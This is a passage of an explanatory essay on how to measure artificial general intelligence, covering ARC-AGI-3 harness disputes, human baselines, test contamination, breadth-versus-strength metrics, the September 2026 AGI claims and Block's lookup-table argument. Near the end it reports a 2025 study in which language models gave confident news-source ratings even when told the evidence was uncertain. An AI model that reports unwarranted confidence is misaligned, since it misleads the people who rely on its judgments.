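OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning as they work and summarise it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to a harness that discarded this reasoning and cut off older history, which made it hard for the model to learn over time. When OpenAI fixed both problems, the model's score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent. ARC Prize later added its own adapted harness that preserves this reasoning. With it, GPT-6 Astra finished games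 more than three times as fast and processed about half as much text.

Some critics think the adapted score credits the model with what the software achieved. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this complaint about the 99.9 per cent, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that OpenAI's rivals can't use its setup. Part of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 comes from the change of harness, so it is certainly wrong to call the whole difference progress. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

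But the standard harness also affects the score, by making the model forget. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge about it, but accepts general settings available to all of a developer's customers, provided that everyone reports the settings and the cost. This fits his definition, because a working memory doesn't give the model a designer's knowledge of the games, as a built-in strategy would. The people who took the test could remember their earlier moves, so in this respect the adapted setup is closer to theirs.

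Tests of special-purpose harnesses support the distinction. Researchers at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 using three of the public games. In a variant of another game, the model scored 0 per cent without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it, but in a different game it scored 0 per cent with or without it.

The choice of setup also affects which model scores higher. In November, Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra led on the adapted one.

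### How people set the standard

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public in San Francisco. They attended 90-minute sessions and received about $130, plus $5 for every game they completed. They had one attempt at each game and no instructions, and nobody told them the games were a test for AI. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them had completed.

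"People can solve every game" means that somebody could solve each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. For the 25 public games, which ARC Prize made easier than the private ones, the published figures add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. *momom2's shortform* objects that the scoring almost guarantees people a high mark, penalizes machines that fall slightly short and hides better-than-human results.

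The objection is partly right. For each level, ARC Prize compares the machine's number of actions with the median among people who completed that level. People who got stuck are left out, so on a hard level the standard may come from two or three good players. In March, this made the human lead look larger than a comparison with randomly chosen people would have, though the lead would have been very large either way. A machine that beats the standard has used fewer actions than the typical successful player.

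ARC Prize loosened the scoring in April. It changed the human standard from the second-best player, which gave lucky early moves too much influence, to the median player. It also began allowing scores of up to 115 per cent on a level, so that a machine could make up for a weak level with better play elsewhere. The total still can't exceed 100, but ARC Prize reports results beyond the human level separately. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

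GPT-6 Astra needed less experience than people did, at least in these games. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, because it thought even a machine that solved a game would need much more trial and error. The results count against a fallback argument for the human advantage, that a person will always learn an unfamiliar job before a machine can.

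### What a high score shows

By Chollet's definition, a score of 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 is not enough to establish how intelligent a system is. The number of actions reflects how much experience the player needed in the game, but the formula also includes what the player knew beforehand, which the test doesn't measure. The learner that scored 2 on a task of difficulty 8 had 2 units each of prior knowledge and experience. Another learner that needed the same experience but started with 38 units of prior knowledge would score 8 ÷ (38 + 2) = 0.2. The full formula would give it an even lower score, because knowing more at the start also lowers the difficulty. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions, so both learners could get the same score on it.

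The designers try to deal with this by making prior knowledge useless. A model trained on every law report in English gets no help from them in a game about coloured blocks, and Chollet's formula gives little weight to irrelevant knowledge. People also bring prior knowledge, since most adults have played a video game. The important factor is how closely a model's training resembled the test.

The training data of leading models probably closely resembled the two older tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it gave the model grids of numbers without naming the test or mentioning colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code that ARC puzzles use. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as strong evidence that the model had trained on plenty of ARC material. It also describes how a developer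 could go much further by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with leading models, whether or not anyone intended it. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 therefore show that a model is good at such puzzles, but are weak evidence that it learns efficiently.

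ARC-AGI-3 has better protection. It has 110 private games, which the designers made harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. They also compared the games with each other, treating two as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

This makes it hard to memorise answers, but a company can still make thousands of its own practice games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that targeted training may have caused Opus 5's sudden rise, which Anthropic has not explained, and notes that other independent tests showed smaller gains.

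GPT-6 Astra's notes suggest that it does work out the rules during play. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where things were, how they affected each other and which moves to make in what order. A model can't have memorised such notes for a game it has never seen. It may well have learned how to make them by practising on similar games, much as a student learns to solve equations by solving many of them. By Chollet's formula, that practice counts against the model. But a student who has practised can also solve new equations, and for most purposes we care about how far the ability extends. If GPT-6 Astra can also work out how to use an unfamiliar piece of laboratory equipment, the practice was worthwhile. If it can work out only games on a grid, its result is closer to OpenAI Five's.

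### Thinking time, perception and practical work

The score also leaves out computing, although the foundation describes the number of actions as a single measure that covers data, time, computing and risk. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a machine can think for any length of time between moves without losing marks. GPT-6 Astra's best September run cost about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses, and estimates that the electricity to run a brain for the length of a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

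Chollet anticipated this in 2019. He said people could add efficiency in computing, time, energy and risk to his formula as separate quantities, but he focused on information because he thought it was the most useful guide for research at the time. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots every score against its cost for a similar reason. More reasoning doesn't always cost more. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent for $26,000 at its highest reasoning effort and 35.2 per cent for $50,000 with reasoning turned off. Learning with few actions is also valuable in itself when each action is expensive or dangerous, as it is for someone learning to fly a helicopter.

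It is less clear which ability the games test. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that results depend on perception and not on planning, so a model may fail because it can't make out the shapes in a grid of numbers. The foundation had concluded that perception was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6's score in one game rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent when it had the Duke harness. But that harness let the model run code to pick out information from earlier grids, which may have helped it perceive the grids as well as plan. If perception is the main obstacle, the low scores in March are weaker evidence of how well models learn than they seemed.

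The choice of games affects the comparison with people too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The designers look for things that people can do and machines can't, and they drop games that people fail. This makes the test good for finding gaps in what machines can do, but it can't show that people are better learners in general, because it leaves out whatever machines learn more easily than people do.

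No one has shown that ARC scores predict how well a system does practical work. Chollet admitted in 2019 that he hadn't established this for the original test. He hoped that a machine with human-level scores would be able to learn a wide range of useful tasks from a few demonstrations, but called the idea highly speculative. The connection can be loose. In March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, although programmers were already making heavy use of AI coding agents.

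The foundation can reply that ARC-AGI-1 measured something of practical importance. Scores stayed low while developers made language models bigger, then rose when models began to reason before answering, and these newer models made coding agents so useful. This supports the test, but it is only one case. ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI partly because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have a definite way to win. It is now considering how to test whether a system can come up with new ideas without being given a goal.

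## Measuring breadth separately from strength

Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's both average an agent's results over many tasks. An agent that does all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones can have the same average as an agent that does some of each. In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues proposed giving each agent one score for strength and another for breadth.

### Capability and generality

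Their method starts with a graph. Difficulty, h, runs along the bottom, and the height of the curve, ψ (psi), is the share of tasks at that difficulty that the agent solves. Three quantities come from the curve:

- Capability, Ψ = ∫ψ(h) dh, is the area under the curve. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder has a capability of 4.
- Spread, S = √(2∫hψ(h) dh − Ψ²), is how far the agent departs from that tidy pattern of solving everything up to some point and nothing beyond it.
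- Generality, Γ = 1/S, is high when the spread is low.

The integral ∫hψ(h) dh adds up the difficulties of the agent's successes. For a given capability, it is smallest when the agent succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and fails at every harder one. The spread is then zero and generality is infinite. Replacing an easy success with a hard one increases the spread.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. A steady agent always succeeds up to 3, succeeds half the time from 3 to 5, and never succeeds above 5. Its capability is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. Its integral is 8.5, so its spread is √(17 − 16) = 1. A patchy agent solves 40 per cent of the tasks at every difficulty. Its capability is also 4, but its integral is 20, so its spread is √(40 − 16) ≈ 4.90. The table also includes a third agent, which fails every easy task.

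| Agent | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Everything up to 3, half from 3 to 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Patchy | 40% at every difficulty | 4 | 4.90 | 0.20 |
| Upside-down | Nothing up to 6, everything from 6 to 10 | 4 | 6.93 | 0.14 |

The difference matters to anyone who assigns work. An employer can give the steady agent any task below difficulty 3 without supervising it. The patchy agent will fail six tasks in ten, and the employer can't predict which six from their difficulty.

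An agent can be general without being strong. For example, an agent that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none harder has perfect generality.

Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues can measure breadth without a list of subjects. An agent that knows no geometry fails even the easy geometry tasks, which lowers the left end of its curve. Counting the subjects an agent can handle is a more obvious measure, but the count depends on whether, say, algebra and geometry are one subject or two.

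The formula measures breadth within the collection of tasks we choose, though, and doesn't measure whether that collection is broad. If we test a chess engine only on chess problems, it solves nearly everything up to a very high difficulty and looks extremely general. If chess is one task in a hundred and the rest are cooking, conversation and tax forms, the engine solves about 1 per cent at every difficulty. Its capability is then 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 10. Its generality falls to about 1, which equals the steady agent's only because an agent with so few successes has little to spread out.

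### People, animals and machines

The researchers converted generality to a number between −1 and 1 so that they could compare tests with different scales. An agent that does equally well at every difficulty gets 0, and one that does worse on easy tasks than on hard ones gets less than 0.

In a test of 23 mazes, 496 people had an average generality of 0.31, and about 13 per cent scored below 0. Generality had almost no correlation with capability (0.03). On letter puzzles, 48 people had an average generality of 0.45, and the more capable people also tended to be more general.

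Twelve computer programs attempted the same puzzles. Two of them, built around regular steps through the alphabet, had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but missed simple series of other kinds. The researchers also reanalysed a test in which people and programs had to learn how a simple environment worked. On that test, the programs were more general than the people.

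In a picture test, people, macaques and six neural networks saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. People came first in both capability and generality, and people and monkeys were consistently better than the networks on the easiest images. The networks date from 2018 or earlier, and the paper's conclusion that people tended to be more general than other animals and AI systems predates today's general-purpose models.

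The hardest result to interpret comes from a test in which ten rats had to tell a new smell from up to 72 they had already met. Most of the rats did about as well with many smells as with few, so their generality was low. This could mean that rats' abilities are uneven, or that the number of smells isn't what makes the task hard for them. The researchers accept that a group's average generality partly reflects how well the chosen scale measures difficulty.

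### Choosing a difficulty scale

The choice of difficulty scale can change which program ranks highest. The researchers compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. When they graded each flower's difficulty by how many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to another species, the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they graded it by how many questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the most general program was a support vector machine. The most capable program also changed.

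Stretching the difficulty scale can also change an agent's measured capability. Suppose we relabel the tasks between 5 and 10 so that they run from 5 to 15. The agents' answers stay the same, and the steady agent still has a capability of 4, but the patchy agent's rises to 0.4 × 15 = 6. To say that one agent is stronger, we need a scale on which a step at the top means the same as a step at the bottom. The number of smells to remember is at least a real quantity, but it is much less clear how to place making an omelette and proving a theorem on one scale. The researchers leave a universal measure of difficulty to future work.

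A jagged profile, in which great strengths sit beside surprising weaknesses, is partly a result of using people as the standard. Machines look patchy when we take the shortcut of calling a task easy if most people can do it, because they fail at some things that any child can do. If we called a task easy when most computers could do it, multiplying two ten-digit numbers would be among the easiest tasks, and people would look patchy instead.

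Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that researchers should test for generality instead of intelligence. They note that models with higher ARC-AGI scores don't always do better in LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. They credit their formula for spread to the 2021 work, but theirs measures a different quantity, how widely successes are scattered around their average difficulty. It gives a generality of 0.43 to an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 4, but only 0.15 to one that solves everything up to difficulty 8. The original formula counts both as perfectly general, which is surely what we want, since the second can do everything the first can.

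### Scoring ten human abilities

Another way to measure breadth is to test an AI on a list of abilities taken from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of studies of how people's scores on different tests vary together. The test covers ten domains worth 10 points each, and a score of 100 means AGI.

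| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the questions are simple. One tests memory storage by having the system repeat a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Another tests retrieval by asking what strategy Napoleon used in his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that he never had such a campaign. GPT-5 scored zero on avoiding made-up answers of this kind.

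Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents somebody who has mastered everything on the list, including calculus, so most educated adults would score below 100. GPT-5's score of 57 therefore doesn't mean that it had 57 per cent of an ordinary adult's abilities. We would need scores from a good sample of people to know how far below 100 most educated adults would be.

Hendrycks and colleagues also designed the test to catch what they call "capability contortions", where a system uses a strength to get round a weakness. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories can reread a project's whole history each time it is asked a question. On the outcome view, this is fine as long as the work gets done. They reply that the workaround takes a lot of computation and fails when a task depends on weeks of experience. That is a good reason to test memory over weeks, but it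 doesn't show that a workaround that remained effective for weeks would be worse than remembering.

These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the 2025 scores. Newer models would probably do better in some areas. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, but GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that this gap has narrowed. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so the scale can't show any later progress there.

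Memory has changed less. The consultancy Forrester notes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra loses what it learned during an ARC game when the run ends.

### How far strengths can make up for gaps

Adding up the ten scores lets a strength in one domain offset a gap in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would score 90 out of 100. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

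A geometric mean is stricter. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so one zero makes the result zero, and GPT-5 drops from 57 per cent to 0.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the two means as points on a dial. The dial is an exponent, p, in the formula:

mean = (average of each score raised to the power p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. As p falls without limit, only the lowest score counts. Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1, which gives GPT-5 a coherence score of 24 per cent and GPT-4 a score of 7 per cent.

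Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5. The mean would be 0 if the calculation did not replace a score of zero with one millionth of full marks. A replacement value a thousand times smaller would lower the mean to 8 per cent. With a true zero, every mean from p = 0 downwards would be zero, so half of Fourati's range of p would contribute nothing.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 1 per cent of full marks, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 39 per cent. Raising the memory score further, to 30 per cent, would be far more useful but would lift the mean only to 54 per cent. Giving a very poor memory a token mark would therefore change the result more than a substantial improvement in the memory itself.

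Fourati defends the coherence score partly on the grounds that it agrees with other tests. GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to its coherence score of 24 per cent than to the 57 per cent. This is weak support, because percentages from different tests have no common unit. The better argument is that abilities depend on each other. For example, someone who can't remember the start of a meeting can't sum it up, however well they reason.

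But people can lack one ability entirely and still be generally intelligent. A person who has been deaf from birth and uses sign language would score about zero for auditory processing, and the geometric mean would then wrongly put their general intelligence at about zero.

How far a strength can offset a gap depends on the work. Interpreting at a conference takes hearing, working memory and two languages at once, and an interpreter who can't hear the speaker can't make up for it by being good at calculus. But a small firm that needs its accounts done on Monday and its website fixed on Tuesday can still use a system that can do only one of these jobs. An ordinary average suits the firm's needs, while interpreting calls for a strict mean, so neither is correct for every kind of work.

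The choice of domains matters as much as the choice of mean. *A minimal dynamical model* cites a version of the psychological theory with 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch, but reduces the ten AGI domains to two dimensions. Averaging only GPT-5's scores for general knowledge and on-the-spot reasoning would give it 80 per cent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), by contrast, gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability, so a system with full marks for thinking but no body would get 50 per cent.

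### Levels and profiles

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid called Levels of AGI, which rates systems by strength and separately classes them as narrow or general. The first two levels of strength are "no AI" and "emerging". A study guide called *AGI* lists the levels above them as competent (the 50th percentile of human performance), expert (the 90th), virtuoso (the 99th) and superhuman. A chess engine that beats everyone is superhuman but narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, reports that leading language models rank as "emerging AGI" under the framework and that no public system had reached "competent AGI", the level closest to what most people mean by AGI.

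Like the 2021 measure, the grid separates breadth from strength, but it has only two grades of breadth. It also gives each system a single level of strength, which works for a chess engine but not for a model that gets full marks in mathematics and none in memory.

In Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) replace the single level with a profile of ten faculties, such as attention, learning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and social cognition. They propose giving the same private tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, then reporting what percentage of people each system beats in each faculty. They haven't scored any real system yet, and they say several faculties, including learning, lack good tests.

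Their proposal adds the human comparison that the ten-domain score lacks, but a profile can still mislead. One of their examples is a system above the human median in all ten faculties, which they describe as matching at least half the people in the sample. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The true share is larger, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but it must be well under half, so a system could fail this standard and still be broader than a typical person.

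Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who study the governance of AI agents, treat generality as one of four properties that come in degrees, along with autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings) and the complexity of its goals. Their scheme describes what kind of agent a system is, whereas Morris's levels describe how close it is to AGI. A self-driving car is narrow but acts alone on public roads, while a chatbot may discuss anything but do nothing until somebody types. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses five dimensions to assess how far a system is an agent, and breadth isn't one of them.

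### The AGI claims of September 2026

Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. Since neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang had defined AGI, the only way to assess their claims is to try several definitions.

| Definition | What it asks for | GPT-6 Astra |
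|---|---|---|
| Performance | Beats an educated adult at many cognitive tasks | Meets it |
| Forrester's first stage | Competent work in one domain under close supervision | Meets it, narrowly |
| Learning efficiency | Learns new skills from little experience | Strong evidence from games, little from elsewhere |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
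| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten domains | No published score; memory probably falls short |
| Profile of Burnell and colleagues | Above the human median in ten faculties | Nobody has run the tests |

The performance definition is the easiest to meet because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks. In June 2026 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tested a similar claim about the models of 2024 and 2025 and found that only a performance definition supported it. Its finding that the claim failed on learning efficiency relied on a best competition score of 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, so later results have made that finding the most outdated.

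One advantage of Forrester's criteria is that they were published in August 2025, a year before Astra. Forrester credits the model with building its own tools during ARC games and learning within a session, and calls collaboration its weakest point. But a stage that requires only competence within a specific domain doesn't test for generality, because a good specialist could pass it.

OpenAI's charter is harder to satisfy. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, says the claims about Astra have serious flaws when judged by OpenAI's definitions. AGI Society lists OpenAI's reported scores of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. These scores don't compare Astra with workers across the economy, and neither test includes physical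 work such as lifting a patient or wiring a house, so they don't show whether Astra meets the charter's condition.

Some critics set a much stricter test. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he was sure somebody would find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. One such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches people at everything, but not the claim that it is as broad as a typical person, who also fails at things other people find trivial.

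Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the ten-domain definition, complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He pointed instead to ten tasks he had chosen with Miles Brundage, an AI researcher. They would count success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality, so a system could fail two tasks and still meet that standard. Forrester objects that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence, which would make the list a test of strength more than of breadth.

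Measuring breadth also requires specifying which system's abilities are being counted. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that a stronger, unreleased model produced the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it. The result counts as something OpenAI's systems can do together, but finding the proof doesn't count towards Astra's breadth.

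## Whether the same results can come without intelligence

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent only on what it does, so a person who thinks through each answer and a machine that copies the same answers from a list would get the same score. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to argue that intelligence can't be a matter of behaviour alone.

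### Block's lookup table

Block's target is the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He describes a machine that has this capacity and works as follows:

1. The conversation has a fixed length, say an hour. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite.
2. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation in which the second speaker's replies make sense. To sound convincing, they might answer as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
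3. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence.
4. The judge types again. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, types the fourth sentence of one of them, and carries on in this way until the hour is up.

Block's machine, which takes its replies from a list its programmers wrote, would pass Turing's test whatever the judge asked. Yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of the pun and put it in the list. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

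Block also gives a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and plays each grandmaster's moves against the other. He seems to play brilliantly, but he read about the trick in a comic book, so we can't judge his intelligence from the games.

None of this requires an intelligent being to think as people do. Block says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours, and he accepts that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would be intelligent in its own way. He rules out only machines that produce their replies by looking them up in a table. Chollet's measure would give the table a score near zero for much the same reason, since its programmers supplied everything it needs in advance.

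### The size of the table

Suppose the judge can choose from only ten sentences at each turn. Because a sensible reply depends on everything said before, the table must store one reply for every possible sequence of the judge's sentences. That takes 10 replies for the first turn, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third, or 1,110 in total. Each further turn makes the table about ten times as large.

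Block considers an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour-long conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The programmers can save space by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say. The number of conversations then depends only on the judge's 50 sentences, but it is still 10⁷⁵⁰. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ particles. If each particle could hold one reply, there would be enough for every possible sequence of five sentences from the judge (10⁷⁵), but not of six (10⁹⁰).

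So nobody could build the table, and some defenders of conversation tests think this defeats the argument. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls memorised answers the best argument against such tests and introduces a paper that replies to it, "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines". Block answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible. If intelligence meant the capacity to give sensible replies, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a four-sided triangle, but a very large table does not seem contradictory.

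Block is right about the definition, but a test can provide good evidence of something without defining it. For that purpose, it matters a great deal that the table is impossible. A language model that takes up ten terabytes, or 8 × 10¹³ bits, has less than a tenth of a bit, on Block's figures, for each sentence a judge might begin with. If it replies sensibly to nearly all of them, it can't be looking the replies up and must be working them out from something much more compact. Breadth with limited storage is therefore evidence of real processing, though the processing could still be crude. ELIZA, the chat program from the 1960s, also replies to anything with very little storage, mostly by picking out a keyword and turning the sentence round. The evidence is strong only when the replies stay good over a long conversation on subjects the judge chooses.

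The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought the purpose of intelligence was to avoid an explosion of possibilities. The definition could therefore also require a system to reply sensibly without needing exponentially more resources as the conversation gets longer. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition about how the system works internally. He also suspects that people may only postpone the explosion, in which case the new definition might exclude humans.

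Block then describes a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It reuses the same equations throughout, so it need not become enormously larger to handle a longer conversation. He thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, but the example is much less convincing than the table, because the calculation would reproduce every step of your brain's thinking, which the table leaves out.

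*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's replies, not its inner workings, reveal its lack of intelligence. Block had considered whether a machine might give itself away because a table written last year can't discuss this week's news. He replied that this wouldn't show a lack of intelligence, since Robinson Crusoe couldn't discuss the news either.

### The case that current models have general intelligence

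In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues concluded that by reasonable standards it does. Their argument relies heavily on behaviour. The four work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science at the University of California San Diego.

They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. This requires breadth (ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that they think any exact threshold for either would be arbitrary, so they rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

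In an article for their university, Erika Johnson describes the three levels of evidence they use:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They judged that leading models had reached the first two. They don't require the third, because hardly any people reach it.

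We conclude that other people are intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we usually ask for much less than an olympiad medal. Chen and colleagues also think that if general intelligence best explains such behaviour in a person, we should accept the same explanation for a machine, unless we can name something that intelligence requires and the machine lacks. They consider the usual candidates and reject each one.

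Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence doesn't require a body. Stephen Hawking, they say, communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. This seems right about intelligence in general. But their definition counts the tasks that people can do, and Daniel Story pointed out in a comment on Daily Nous that some of those involve controlling a body. Chen and colleagues can leave those tasks out, but they need a reason other than that doing so favours language models.

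Critics also complain that language models act only when somebody gives them a task. Chen and colleagues agree that they mostly do, but argue that an Oracle of Delphi that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never volunteered anything. Critics also object that models make things up, and Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and state them confidently. That is true, but human experts can often tell you which of their answers are likely to be wrong, so this reply needs evidence about how well models can do the same.

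Their weakest reply is about learning. A child learns a word from a few examples while a language model needs vast numbers, but they argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. As with the two omelette cooks, we can't tell from their equal skill which player would learn something new faster, and a definition of *general* intelligence should take some account of that.

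They also set a low bar for having a model of the world, requiring only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different. Block's table would pass, because its programmers would have stored answers to such questions too.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin used the table against them in another comment on Daily Nous. He denied that treating people and machines differently is bias. When a person gives a sensible answer, we also know that it came from a human brain that works roughly as ours does. Similarly, an apple buyer can normally trust a quick look, but should look harder in a town full of wax-fruit makers.

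Maudlin is right that such background knowledge counts. It weakens the inference for a machine, but doesn't establish by how much, and better evidence could make up the difference. He also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

### Similar answers from different processes

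*Nature* later published a short reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, makes two main objections. The first is that success on benchmarks isn't the same as flexibility. A model trained on material very similar to the test may do badly when the conditions change slightly. They cite a 2025 study of medical AI in which models became unstable after small changes to the questions. The models also stayed accurate when key information was missing, which suggests that they weren't relying on it.

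Their other objection is close to Block's: similar behaviour can come from very different processes. They give two examples.

In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without people. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen, so they had done more than memorise. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say, correctly, that this doesn't show that pigeons can think abstractly or reason flexibly outside the task. We would find the pigeons' limits by giving them other tasks. The experiment is a reason not to infer broad ability from one narrow success, but Chen and colleagues were arguing from success in many areas.

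The second example is a 2025 study that asked people and language models to judge the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The models' final ratings often matched the people's. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, saying they lacked corroboration or worried about the consequences of a mistake. The models tended to give confident ratings even when the material they received stated that the evidence was uncertain.

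This is a better example, and it matters in practice because an editor who saw only the ratings might trust a model with exactly the cases it handles worst. But confidence is also behaviour, and the researchers found the difference by looking at more of what the models did. The study therefore supports broader tests, not the view that behaviour is poor evidence. Looking inside would be necessary only for a machine like Block's, which matches a person in every possible response. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its findings may not hold for current ones.

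The critics' position also has some tension. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as part of the original meaning of AGI, but that definition doesn't depend on the process used to get results.

Later events in 2026 have overtaken several of their empirical claims:

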